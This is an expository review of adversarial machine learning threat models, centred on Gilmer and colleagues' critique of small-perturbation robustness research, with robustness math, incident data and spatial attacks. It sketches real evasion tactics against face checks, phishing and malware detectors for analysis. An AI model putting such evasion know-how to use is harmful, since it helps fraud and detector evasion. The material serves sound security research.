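| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random draw from the data, which the attacker does not choose | A changed version in which a person cannot detect any change |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random draw from the data, which the attacker does not choose | Any changed version that keeps the content, so that a picture of a particular person still clearly shows that person |
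| Non-suspicious input | None required | Any input that a person would take for a real one |
| Content-constrained input | None required | Any input that carries the required content, such as a picture of a cat, though not of one particular cat |
| Unconstrained input | None required | Anything |

The first category has a looser variant, in which an attack works better when fewer people notice the change but can still succeed if someone notices. The fourth category also covers cases where human perception does not matter. Malware, for example, must still do its damage, whatever its code looks like.

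The difference between preserving content and merely containing it comes from older work on spam. Barreno and colleagues distinguished a spammer who needs to get one particular message through a filter from one who will settle for any message.

Indistinguishable changes also preserve content, so a model robust to every content-preserving change would be robust to every indistinguishable one, but not vice versa. The standard rules come closest to the indistinguishable category, although an Lp ball leaves out many changes that people hardly notice.

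Tools and the physical world also limit what attackers can do, but Gilmer and colleagues treat these limits as a separate matter. A disguised attacker's original face matters as a starting point only if the defender sees it before the disguise goes on. Otherwise the defender can judge only whether the disguised face looks real, and its distance from the original face doesn't affect security.

### Goals, knowledge and the order of play

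Gilmer and colleagues assume that every attack, targeted or untargeted, succeeds by causing a labelling error. They add that if the attacker can reach the real goal more easily without causing such an error, the game may leave out something important about the system's security.

The attacker's assumed knowledge should also depend on the system. A social media site might ban a user the first time they try to upload a pornographic image, so an attacker may get very few chances to query the filter. Gilmer and colleagues quote Huang and colleagues, who warn that a designer should assume little will stay secret, but that a model of an all-knowing attacker may be too pessimistic.

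Unclear rules about who moves first had already caused problems for methods that detect adversarial images by their statistics, which several groups had proposed. Such a method can work if the attacker commits first but may fail against one who adapts to the detector, and Carlini and Wagner broke many of these methods. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules might have avoided this cycle of proposing and breaking detectors. Biggio, Fumera and Roli had already distinguished the two cases as reactive defence, which adapts to existing attacks, and proactive defence, which has to anticipate them.

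A game may also repeat, as it does between spammers and spam filters, which lets each side adapt to the other. If the game is played in real time, the computing power each side needs matters too.

### Attackers with something to gain

For each set of rules, Gilmer and colleagues wanted at least one example of a system that someone would want to attack that way. They called their own examples sketches and did not claim to fully understand the systems involved.

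A pirate who restreams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the original. The fight must stay watchable, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with a cropped picture or a large added background. Pirates already crop streams and film television screens, and Gilmer and colleagues cite a news report of pirates who hid films inside 360-degree videos.

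A person who posts compromising images of someone to harass them also has to preserve content, since the picture must clearly show the victim. The people who see the image are neutral. By contrast, a "content troll" who wants to get any objectionable material onto a social network has only a content constraint. The troll can start from any illicit image, so a defence should be tested against attackers who have that choice.

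Voice assistants might be a case where an attacker needs input that doesn't sound suspicious. An attacker could hide a command to unlock a security system or buy something in a voicemail or a television advertisement. The example works only if a person is listening and the device does not announce what it is about to do. If the attacker doesn't care about a spoken reply, they probably don't care whether the original sound is suspicious either, and the attack becomes unconstrained. Researchers had tried both commands that people cannot understand and recordings that were 99% similar to a clean one. Gilmer and colleagues ask how much less suspicious the second kind would be than a short burst of noise, and say the answer depends on where the device is.

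Gilmer and colleagues found face recognition more convincing. Suppose cameras look for a group of banned people, while guards who don't know the faces watch for odd behaviour. The group needs to get only one member inside, and that person can wear any disguise that leaves a mostly uncovered, real-looking face. If there are no guards, the input is unconstrained. It is also unconstrained when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition, because there is no witness to deceive. They point to an earlier demonstration that fooled the iPhone X.

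Spammers and malware authors are the most familiar attackers, and both have a financial motive. Spammers may design an image containing an advertisement from scratch to get past filters, so there is no original for it to resemble. Malware authors can use any program that runs and delivers the harmful payload. Companies often assume that a determined attacker can fool their statistical malware detectors. They may therefore use the detectors to catch known malware from unsophisticated attackers, or to send files to the right experts.

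### The motivating examples

The most common other example in papers on defences was a stop sign with tiny alterations that cause a self-driving car to misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model, from every angle and in any light, whereas subtle alterations take expertise and may not work on the car's actual system. Wind also blows signs over, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them, so designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing and misleading signs anyway. Even the physical attack by Evtimov and colleagues, which papers cited for this example, used obvious changes.

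Some defence papers considered malware authors who could change only a few of the features that a detector extracts from a program. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that a malware author would start from a randomly chosen malicious file and limit the changes in this way. The author can rewrite the code however they like as long as it works. Sophisticated malware authors already write viruses that encrypt their payload and randomise the decryption routine. A detector could still be useful if it relied on features that are hard to change.

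In the face-recognition example, an attacker wears specially printed glasses to pass a checkpoint as a particular employee. A guard at the checkpoint may compare the attacker's face with the photograph the system retrieves, and the glasses will not fool the guard. A high-quality prosthetic disguise could fool both the guard and the system. If the guard doesn't check the photograph, the attacker only has to avoid looking suspicious, which allows far more than small changes in appearance.

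For traffic cameras, the proposed attack was a licence plate that looks normal but that the software misreads. The driver would have some reason to keep the plate looking normal, in case the police stopped the car for something else. But people can review the photographs, and anyone who receives a ticket by mistake can challenge it in court, so a misread number would only guarantee that a person looks at the picture. Gilmer and colleagues expect the driver to prefer something that also defeats human reviewers, such as a spray that overexposes photographs of the plate, a retractable cover or fake mud.

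The last example was a cheque that a bank machine reads as a larger amount than the one written on it. The mismatch between the cheque image and the transaction would only help a bank teller reverse the payment sooner. Ordinary forgery leaves no such mismatch and already works without machine learning.

Only some of these examples support replacing the norm ball with a wider action space. The cases of the malware author and the disguised intruder do, because these attackers need the system to make a mistake but can make large changes to cause it. Knocking over a stop sign or forging a cheque does not exploit a classifier's mistake, so these cases count against research on unrestricted adversarial images as much as against research on small changes. Gilmer and colleagues reasoned about what attackers would prefer but did not measure how well the alternatives work or what they cost.

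### Why subtlety might still matter

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system in which the attacker must use an indistinguishable change, and had found no compelling example by the time of writing. They accepted that such a case might emerge later. Even then, they wanted researchers to study many sets of rules and to support work on small changes with evidence from the particular case.

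They also agreed that many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, because the attack is then easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it. For example, a road crew will probably put a fallen stop sign back up, but a stop sign with a few marks that look like wear could stay in place for months.

Gilmer and colleagues reply that keeping a change invisible helps an attacker but isn't required. If an invisible change fails, the attacker can try a visible one or start from a different image. This is a good reason not to call a model secure just because it resists small changes. Such resistance can still be useful, because attackers who have to make more visible changes are more likely to be caught. How useful it is depends on whether someone is watching and on the defence's side effects. Many defences increase errors on ordinary images, which helps an attacker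 who submits unmodified images until the model misclassifies one.

It is hard to imagine a future system that would strictly require an attacker's input to be indistinguishable from the original. A person would have to compare each input with a trusted original and then let the machine classify the submitted copy, even though the machine could classify the original instead. It is easier to imagine a system where people see only the submitted input, but there the attacker only needs an input that doesn't look suspicious.

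Goodfellow, one of the five authors, added a reservation in a footnote. He considers research on small-norm changes useful basic research when it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, and thinks it may later matter for the kinds of security the paper discusses. This fits the paper's main recommendation, to present such work as a contribution to machine learning unless it has a concrete security case. The paper also says the errors that small-norm attacks reveal are worth removing if possible.

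### Distance as a measure of effort

Gilmer and colleagues present their taxonomy as an extension of Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy, which separates causative from exploratory attacks. As *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) explains, a causative attacker can manipulate both training and test data, while an exploratory attacker can manipulate only test data. Researchers now usually call these poisoning and evasion attacks. Gilmer and colleagues' five action spaces all subdivide the exploratory category.

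Barreno and colleagues also assigned costs to both players for each possible labelling of an input. Gilmer and colleagues simplified this to whether the classifier makes a mistake. This loses some detail in cases such as spam filtering, where blocking an important email is worse than letting an advertisement through.

Researchers studying evasion limited the size of changes before the image literature did, but often for a different reason. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio et al., 2013; posted online in 2017) notes that most earlier work let the attacker change every feature but limited the number of changes or their total cost. Such a limit can represent the attacker's effort. Replacing one word in a spam email takes less work than replacing fifty and keeps more of the sales message, whether or not the reader notices the change.

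The same paper explains why an attacker may not want the smallest possible change. An input that only just crosses the classifier's decision boundary stops working if the defender adjusts the threshold slightly. A better attack aims for an input that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, within whatever limits the application imposes:

$$x^*=\arg\min_{x'} g(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad x'\in\Phi(x)$$

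Here g is a score that is high for inputs the classifier labels malicious, and Φ(x) is the set of modifications available to an attacker who starts from x. The symbol Φ comes from *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, which gives the example of adding instructions that never run to malware. Biggio and Roli's review *Wild Patterns* (2017) includes a distance limit among the constraints and applies it to both images and malware. A norm ball is therefore one possible choice of Φ, and whether it is the right one should depend on the application.

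Gilmer and colleagues accept this use of norms. For example, they exempt from their criticism a paper on spam detection whose attacker can change only a limited number of features, because the paper gives a realistic reason for the limit. They criticize the newer literature for keeping the limit without such a reason, and cite Biggio and Roli's observation that this literature developed largely without close connections to the earlier work.

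### What attackers have done

The predictions of 2018 can now be compared with several records of real attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes some of these attacks in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. ID.me, a face-recognition service that several state agencies used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or presented images and videos of someone else. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driver's licences through the checks, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

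These methods fit the non-suspicious and unconstrained categories, and none requires staying close to an original image. But the figure of 80,000 includes only attempts the company found, so it does not show how many others succeeded.

The best-known study of this question is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022). They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which used deep learning to recognise pages that imitate a real company's website to steal information such as passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to review.

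Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers had used for decades. NIST puts the number of uncertain samples at 4,600 and reports that the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples and that the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images.

The sample is limited to pages near the detector's decision boundary, whereas the attack that Biggio and colleagues recommended aims for a confident mistake. A page that the detector confidently accepted as harmless would never have reached this queue.

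The study's title makes a different claim from that of Gilmer and colleagues. Gradients can be used to find large or small changes, and an attacker without them can still make small changes by trial and error. The cropped and blurred pages support Gilmer and colleagues because the changes are visible and the attackers needed only to keep the page convincing, so they had no original to match pixel by pixel.

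*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan and colleagues' study of how users perceive such pages, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same data. It treats the 9,000 or so pages as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques, though it says these may differ from the techniques in computer vision research because attackers rely on their knowledge of phishing. The disagreement is largely about definitions, since a page that someone deliberately blurs to fool a detector is an adversarial example under the broad definition but usually not under the narrow one.

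Contests show similar behaviour when the organisers do not limit the size of a change. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the winning attack may have taken much more time. *Against All Odds* (2020), a paper on a malware contest, reports that current attacks often exploit simple but effective weak spots, even though researchers have developed more advanced methods. Contestants have a different aim from criminals, but their attacks show what skilled people try first.

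Many supposedly real cases are demonstrations by researchers. In one, described in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), researchers evaded the Cylance antivirus product by appending harmless code from an online gaming repository to ransomware. The addition left the harmful part in place and was not a small perturbation in any visual sense. NIST lists this case with others involving email protection and malware traffic, and says that none led to attacks in the wild. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some would not have achieved a real attacker's goals, which was also the problem with the misread cheque. In others, academics attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

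None of this rules out criminals using small, optimised changes. Indistinguishable changes are meant to go unnoticed, and an attack that nobody notices will not appear in an incident database. In their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They call for research on forensic methods that could identify adversarial examples after an attack.

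### How NIST describes the attacker

NIST's taxonomy describes adversarial examples as modified samples that resemble the original, for instance under some distance metric, and says that they often need only a minimal change. In its account of white-box attacks, the attacker often faces a limit on how large or perceptible the change may be. Since NIST says "often", small changes are common in attacks but not part of every definition.

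NIST asks for different constraints on other kinds of data. An altered text should keep its meaning, and altered network traffic or program code must respect the rules of the application. NIST cites two studies that found that attacks designed for continuous domains such as images produce impossible inputs when applied directly to such data. These constraints are close to what Gilmer and colleagues call a payload constraint.

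However, the taxonomy sorts attackers by what they control rather than by the five action spaces. It describes attackers who control test data as adding perturbations to samples, which does not distinguish an attacker who has to modify a given image from one who can make a new one. A video of another person held up to a camera fits this description poorly, yet NIST counts it as a real evasion attack. The taxonomy's introduction still uses misread stop signs and people in adversarial glasses to illustrate the danger, seven years after Gilmer and colleagues questioned both examples.

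### Attackers with too much knowledge

Gilmer and colleagues objected mainly that the standard attacker has too little freedom to change the input, whereas later critics objected to how much access that attacker has to the model. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers accept attacks under generous assumptions and then expect a defence to withstand almost anything. Eykholt was also a co-author of Evtimov and colleagues' earlier paper on altered road signs.

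Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who makes extra record requests to disguise the one that matters. With full knowledge of the access log, the attack succeeded for 77% of the target requests and 100% of the covering requests. With partial knowledge, the figures fell to 70% and 25%. But by their calculation, even partial knowledge meant knowing about 24,700 requests in a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe 140. The attacker also needed full access to the detection model, and an employee with that much access could probably bypass the detector altogether.

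A deployed model usually has other defences around it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks that need many queries, and relatively few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The detector responds after a delay, so a spammer may not be able to tell which action triggered the response. Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar point in 2018, noting that a voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command and that the iPhone checks a depth map and a heat map as well as a picture of the face. These measures make attacks harder without making the model itself more robust.

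Attackers also have to consider how much money and effort an attack takes, which research papers rarely measure. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, of which 88 concerned attacks on machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. A defence that works only against attackers with little knowledge may be more valuable than its performance against an all-knowing attacker suggests, because attackers with little knowledge are more common.

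*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case about systems that detect intruders on computer networks. It argues that outsiders have neither the gradients of such a system nor a convenient way to query it, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are the most practical attack. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no known intruder has used gradients, and adds no incident data of its own.

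Attackers without gradients may still copy much of what a gradient-based attack does. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to choose which parts of a file to change, then tried many candidates and kept the best. It suggests that a real attacker could pick the candidates at random and otherwise follow the same procedure. Without gradients to identify the parts that matter most, the attacker would need more trials, which could be difficult to run against a system that limits or monitors queries.

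## Test error and what a robustness score measures

Gilmer and colleagues' second criticism concerns the robustness score that defence papers report and the test error that some defences add. It would apply even if real attackers followed the standard rules exactly.

Robust accuracy is an average over random starting images, so it guarantees nothing about any particular image. It also describes an attacker's chance of success only if the attacker has to accept a random image. An attacker who can choose the starting image needs just one on which the attack works.

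### Why reported scores run too high

Nobody can compute even this average exactly for a large network. Deciding whether a norm ball contains a misclassified image is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. A search such as PGD can miss errors, so the robust accuracy it gives is an upper limit on the true figure.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, showed that a reported robustness score can be far above the true figure. They tested logit squeezing, a defence that penalises large output scores during training. On MNIST, a standard 40-step PGD attack left the defended model with 70.6% accuracy. An attack with 200 larger steps reduced this to 39.0%, and repeating that attack from 10,000 random points reduced it to 5.0%. The loss around an image had many small peaks where a gradient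 search could get stuck. An adversarially trained network fell only from 95.2% to 88.0% under the same series of attacks.

Many defences made adversarial examples harder for the usual algorithms to find without removing them. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 such defences. Three papers by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, one of them written with Anish Athalye, showed that these defences were less robust than originally reported.

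Hardness inversion, a term used by Gilmer and colleagues, is a warning sign in which a paper reports higher robustness against a strictly more powerful attacker. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a model should never be more accurate under the best white-box attack than under the best black-box one. Nor should it be more accurate under the best untargeted attack than under the best targeted one. If a paper reports otherwise, its stronger attacker probably used a poor search. This check catches some bad evaluations, but a paper can pass it and still overstate how robust its defence is.

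Gilmer and colleagues did not expect a complete solution because the underlying computation is so hard. As a more reliable but limited alternative, they suggested measuring ordinary error on types of image transformation that the defender had left out of training.

### The test-set attack

In the test-set attack, the attacker submits unmodified natural images until the model gets one wrong. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed was open to this attack, because each misclassified some unmodified test images. They also cite 11 papers whose defences increased the error rate on such images, which made the attack easier.

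If a model misclassifies a share e of natural images, an attacker who draws images at random needs 1/e attempts on average. The chance of at least one error in k attempts is

$$1-(1-e)^k$$

The adversarially trained CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, while ordinary training gave about 95%.

| Clean accuracy | Average attempts per error | Chance of an error within 10 attempts |
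|---|---|---|
| 87.3% | about 8 | 74% |
| 95% | 20 | 40% |

By this measure, the defended network is about two and a half times as easy to attack. The calculation assumes that the attacker can use any error and is free to switch to a different image. It applies to the content troll but not to the pirate, who has to get one particular video past the filter.

Gilmer and colleagues illustrate the attack with "Not Hotdog", a smartphone app that decides whether a photograph contains a hot dog. They searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled it and found, among others, a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The users presumably had no machine learning expertise and knew nothing about the model. Because people post the funny failures and not the correct answers, the collection shows that such errors are easy to find, but not how often they occur.

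Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post by a software engineer outside the field, also took up the argument and concluded that the first threat to plan for is "an army of internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things".

### When a tiny error rate is enough

Reducing test error would defeat the test-set attack, but it might not defeat an attacker who searches for errors. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), usually cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied this on an artificial problem with a known right answer. The data lie on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which sphere a point is on.

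"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. The paper then used a version of PGD that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so that its true class cannot change. This attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

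Gilmer and colleagues later described this as finding errors at a test error below 10⁻⁸. The original paper reports a rate below 1 in 10 million for this network, and 20 million error-free samples alone cannot establish a lower one. It gives much smaller estimates for a simpler network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes. That network classifies every point correctly only if the length of every axis is within a certain range. After training on 1 million points, 325 axes were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. The wrong lengths average out for a typical point, but an attacker can move the point along the badly fitted axes. After training on the full 50 million points, all the axes were within the range and the network had no adversarial examples.

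The paper also proves that, on this dataset, any model with some errors must have them close to most points. Let p be the model's accuracy on the inner sphere, n the number of dimensions, and d(E) the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Then

$$d(E)\leq O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, and O means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. The proof shows that errors are as far as possible from the rest of the sphere when they form a single cap around one pole. But nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to its equator, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator.

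Adversarial Spheres drops the constant in its approximation. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% then gives an average distance to the nearest error of about 0.10, and doubling that distance requires an error rate of about 2 in a million. All 60 networks trained on the spheres, across three designs, came close to the largest distance possible for their error rates. On this dataset, a network can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors.

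Gilmer, Metz and colleagues explain that the theorem doesn't carry over directly to real images, because these vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas a sphere extends equally in all directions. On MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit, by placing all the errors at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. An ordinary network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. So no theorem based on the MNIST error rate alone can explain why real errors are so close, and a defence could move them further away without reducing test error, as adversarial training had already done.

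Khoury and Hadfield-Menell offer another geometric explanation in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018). They suppose that real data occupy a low-dimensional surface within a much larger space, so an attacker can leave the surface in many directions. A model may classify points on the surface well but points just off it badly. This cannot fully explain the errors on the spheres, because the attack found them without leaving the data surface. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

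### Errors under random noise

Real images do show a similar link once random noise is added to them. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started with a linear model, whose decision boundary is flat. Suppose that noise with standard deviation σ on each value makes the model misclassify a share μ of the noisy copies of an image. The L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then exactly

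$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR10 image is 5.54 away, which is σ times the square root of 3,072. A 1% error rate in noise therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is. The distances differ because random noise spreads across thousands of directions and only a little of it points toward the decision boundary, while an attacker can move directly toward it.

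Ford and colleagues found that several CIFAR10 and ImageNet networks came close to this formula, even though neural networks are not linear. An adversarially trained network departed from it most, and its errors were somewhat further away than predicted. So for most networks, adversarial examples are about as close as the networks' performance under noise predicts.

For any model, a theorem gives the same expression as an upper limit on the median distance from a noisy copy of an image to its nearest error. The theorem applies only to noisy images, so the connection for clean images is supported only by experiments. The adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception. It resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but did no better under noise.

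Ford and colleagues used the connection to check defences. They tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy under noise. This test doesn't require the difficult search that a worst-case attack does, but it is still hard to pass. A CIFAR10 network trained on noisy images reached 99.9% accuracy on its training set but only 77.5% on new images with the same noise.

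### Goodfellow's objection

Gilmer and colleagues argued that a classifier that makes mistakes over a larger volume of the input space should, if anything, be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagreed, and the paper includes his view in a separate subsection.

He says that the volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. For ordinary use, what matters is how often the model receives an input it gets wrong. For security, it also matters whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them, and whether different models share them, so that one attack works on several models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which produces a single point for each image. Together these points have zero volume, yet most undefended models misclassify nearly all of them, and an attacker can compute them in one step.

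The spheres results support Goodfellow on this point. An attacker who only tries test inputs would probably give up on a network that makes no errors in 20 million attempts, while a gradient search routinely finds errors in the same network. Clean accuracy measures the danger from the first attacker but is almost no guide to the danger from the second. Defenders still need clean accuracy, and Goodfellow proposes weighing it alongside accuracy on adversarial examples according to the conditions in which the model will be used. Optimising only for clean test images assumes that there is never an attacker, and optimising only for adversarial examples assumes that there always is. He considers both assumptions unrealistic in most cases.

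### How often attacks must occur for a defence to pay

Goodfellow's example of such a weighing comes from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Logits are the raw class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty to adversarial training that grows with the difference between the logits for a clean image and those for its attacked copy. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack. An undefended model scored 0.7%, and their version of adversarial training, which mixed clean and attacked images, scored 3.9%. The new defence had a clean accuracy of 72%, which they called a slight dip.

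Suppose that a share q of all inputs are attacks of the specified kind. A model with clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R then has an overall accuracy of

$$(1-q)\,C+q\,R$$

Setting this equal for an undefended model (C₀, R₀) and a defended one (C₁, R₁) gives the share of attacks at which the defence starts to pay:

$$q^*=\frac{C_0-C_1}{(C_0-C_1)+(R_1-R_0)}$$

The break-even share of attacks for adversarial logit pairing was 7.1%. Since the defence gained 27.2 percentage points under attack, that share corresponds to a loss of about 2 points in clean accuracy. The plain adversarially trained model was more accurate than adversarial logit pairing on clean images and more robust than the undefended model, but at every share of attacks one of the other two models did better overall.

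*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) cast doubt on the robustness figure in July 2018, the month in which Gilmer and colleagues published their paper. Engstrom and colleagues attacked a defended ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They kept the same L∞ budget but allowed up to 1,000 attack steps, where Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its intended wrong label 98.6% of the time. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said that the figures in their paper came from other models, which they had not released.

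Mosbach and colleagues then tested another released model, adapted to a smaller version of ImageNet, and reduced its accuracy under attack from 31.8% to 3.6%. They did find small gains in some other settings. In one, combining logit pairing with full adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. They could not tell whether such gains were real or came from a loss surface that was harder to search.

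If the true robust accuracy is 0.6%, the defended model is no more robust than the undefended one, which scores 0.7%, and its lower clean accuracy makes it worse overall whatever share of inputs are attacks. The formula still holds, but its result depends on a robustness score that a stronger attack can lower at any time. That score also covers only attacks of the specified kind. If an attacker submits natural images until one is misclassified, the defence lowers clean accuracy and provides no benefit.

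### The cost in clean accuracy today

Defences have improved a great deal since 2018, but they still reduce clean accuracy. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) compares undefended models with 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, using entries up to 2024. On CIFAR10 with the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, the most robust model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The best undefended model had 99.5% clean accuracy, 5.9 points higher than the most robust model.

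If the undefended model scores zero under attack, the break-even share is about 7.3%. That is close to the old figure for logit pairing, but this defence has been tested far more thoroughly. The comparison is less favourable under the test-set attack. The defended model misclassifies about one in 16 natural images and the undefended model one in 200. The gap was much narrower in 2017, when the rates were one in 8 and one in 20, because ordinary classifiers have since improved faster than defended ones.

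Part of that gap comes from differences in network design, so Bunzel also compared defended models with undefended ones of the same design where he could find published figures.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Models compared | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR100, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

CIFAR100 has the same format as CIFAR10 but 100 classes. These averages include old and weak defences, so they overstate how much accuracy the best ones lose. The smallest drop in accuracy from the best undefended CIFAR10 model was 4.27 points, for MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

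## Rotations, translations and smooth warps

A spatial attack moves the pixels of an image to new positions and largely preserves their colours. Small rotations and shifts are the simplest spatial attacks. They can take an image far outside any usual norm ball without changing what it shows, and they require no skill.

Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues presented the attack in *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* at a workshop in December 2017, with experiments only on MNIST. The full paper, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), added experiments on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

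### An attack with three settings

The attacker chooses an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

$$\begin{bmatrix}u'\\v'\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}u\\v\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}\delta u\\ \delta v\end{bmatrix}$$

Most pixels land between the points of the pixel grid, so the program computes each new value as a weighted average of the four nearest old ones, a method called bilinear interpolation. Any area that the movement leaves empty turns black. If T stands for the whole transformation, the attacker looks for

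$$\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta}L\big(T(x;\delta u,\delta v,\theta),\,y\big)$$

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. The shift limit was 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR10 and 24 pixels for 299×299 ImageNet images. They chose these limits to keep the images visually similar to the originals.

They searched in three ways for settings that fool the network. The gradient search works like PGD but adjusts the three settings instead of the pixels, starting from random values and taking 200 steps that raise the loss. The grid search tries every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, 775 images in all, and succeeds if the network gets any of them wrong. The organisers of the 2018 contest on unrestricted adversarial examples used a grid attack of this kind in their warm-up.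 The worst-of-k search draws k random settings and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Only the gradient search needs access to the network's internals.

A grid search is possible here because there are only three parameters. Inside a norm ball around a CIFAR10 image, trying just two options for each of the 3,072 pixel values would produce 2³⁰⁷² images.

The table gives the accuracy of normally trained networks, as Engstrom and colleagues measured it.

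| Dataset | Unchanged images | One random transformation | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR10, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy slightly less than a single random rotation and shift did. Ten random tries reduced it far more than either, without any knowledge of the network.

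Rotations reduced accuracy more than translations did. On CIFAR10, a grid search over rotations alone lowered accuracy to 24.7%, and one over translations alone lowered it to 66.2%. The model classified many images correctly under either transformation alone but not under both together.

Rotations and translations fool networks even when no part of the picture leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues put the pictures on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on the padded pictures. The grid attack still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so missing content is not the cause. The way the empty corners are filled does matter to some extent. A CIFAR10 network trained on rotated pictures with black corners scored 59.9% when the attacked pictures also had black corners, and 40.6% when a mirror image of the picture filled them.

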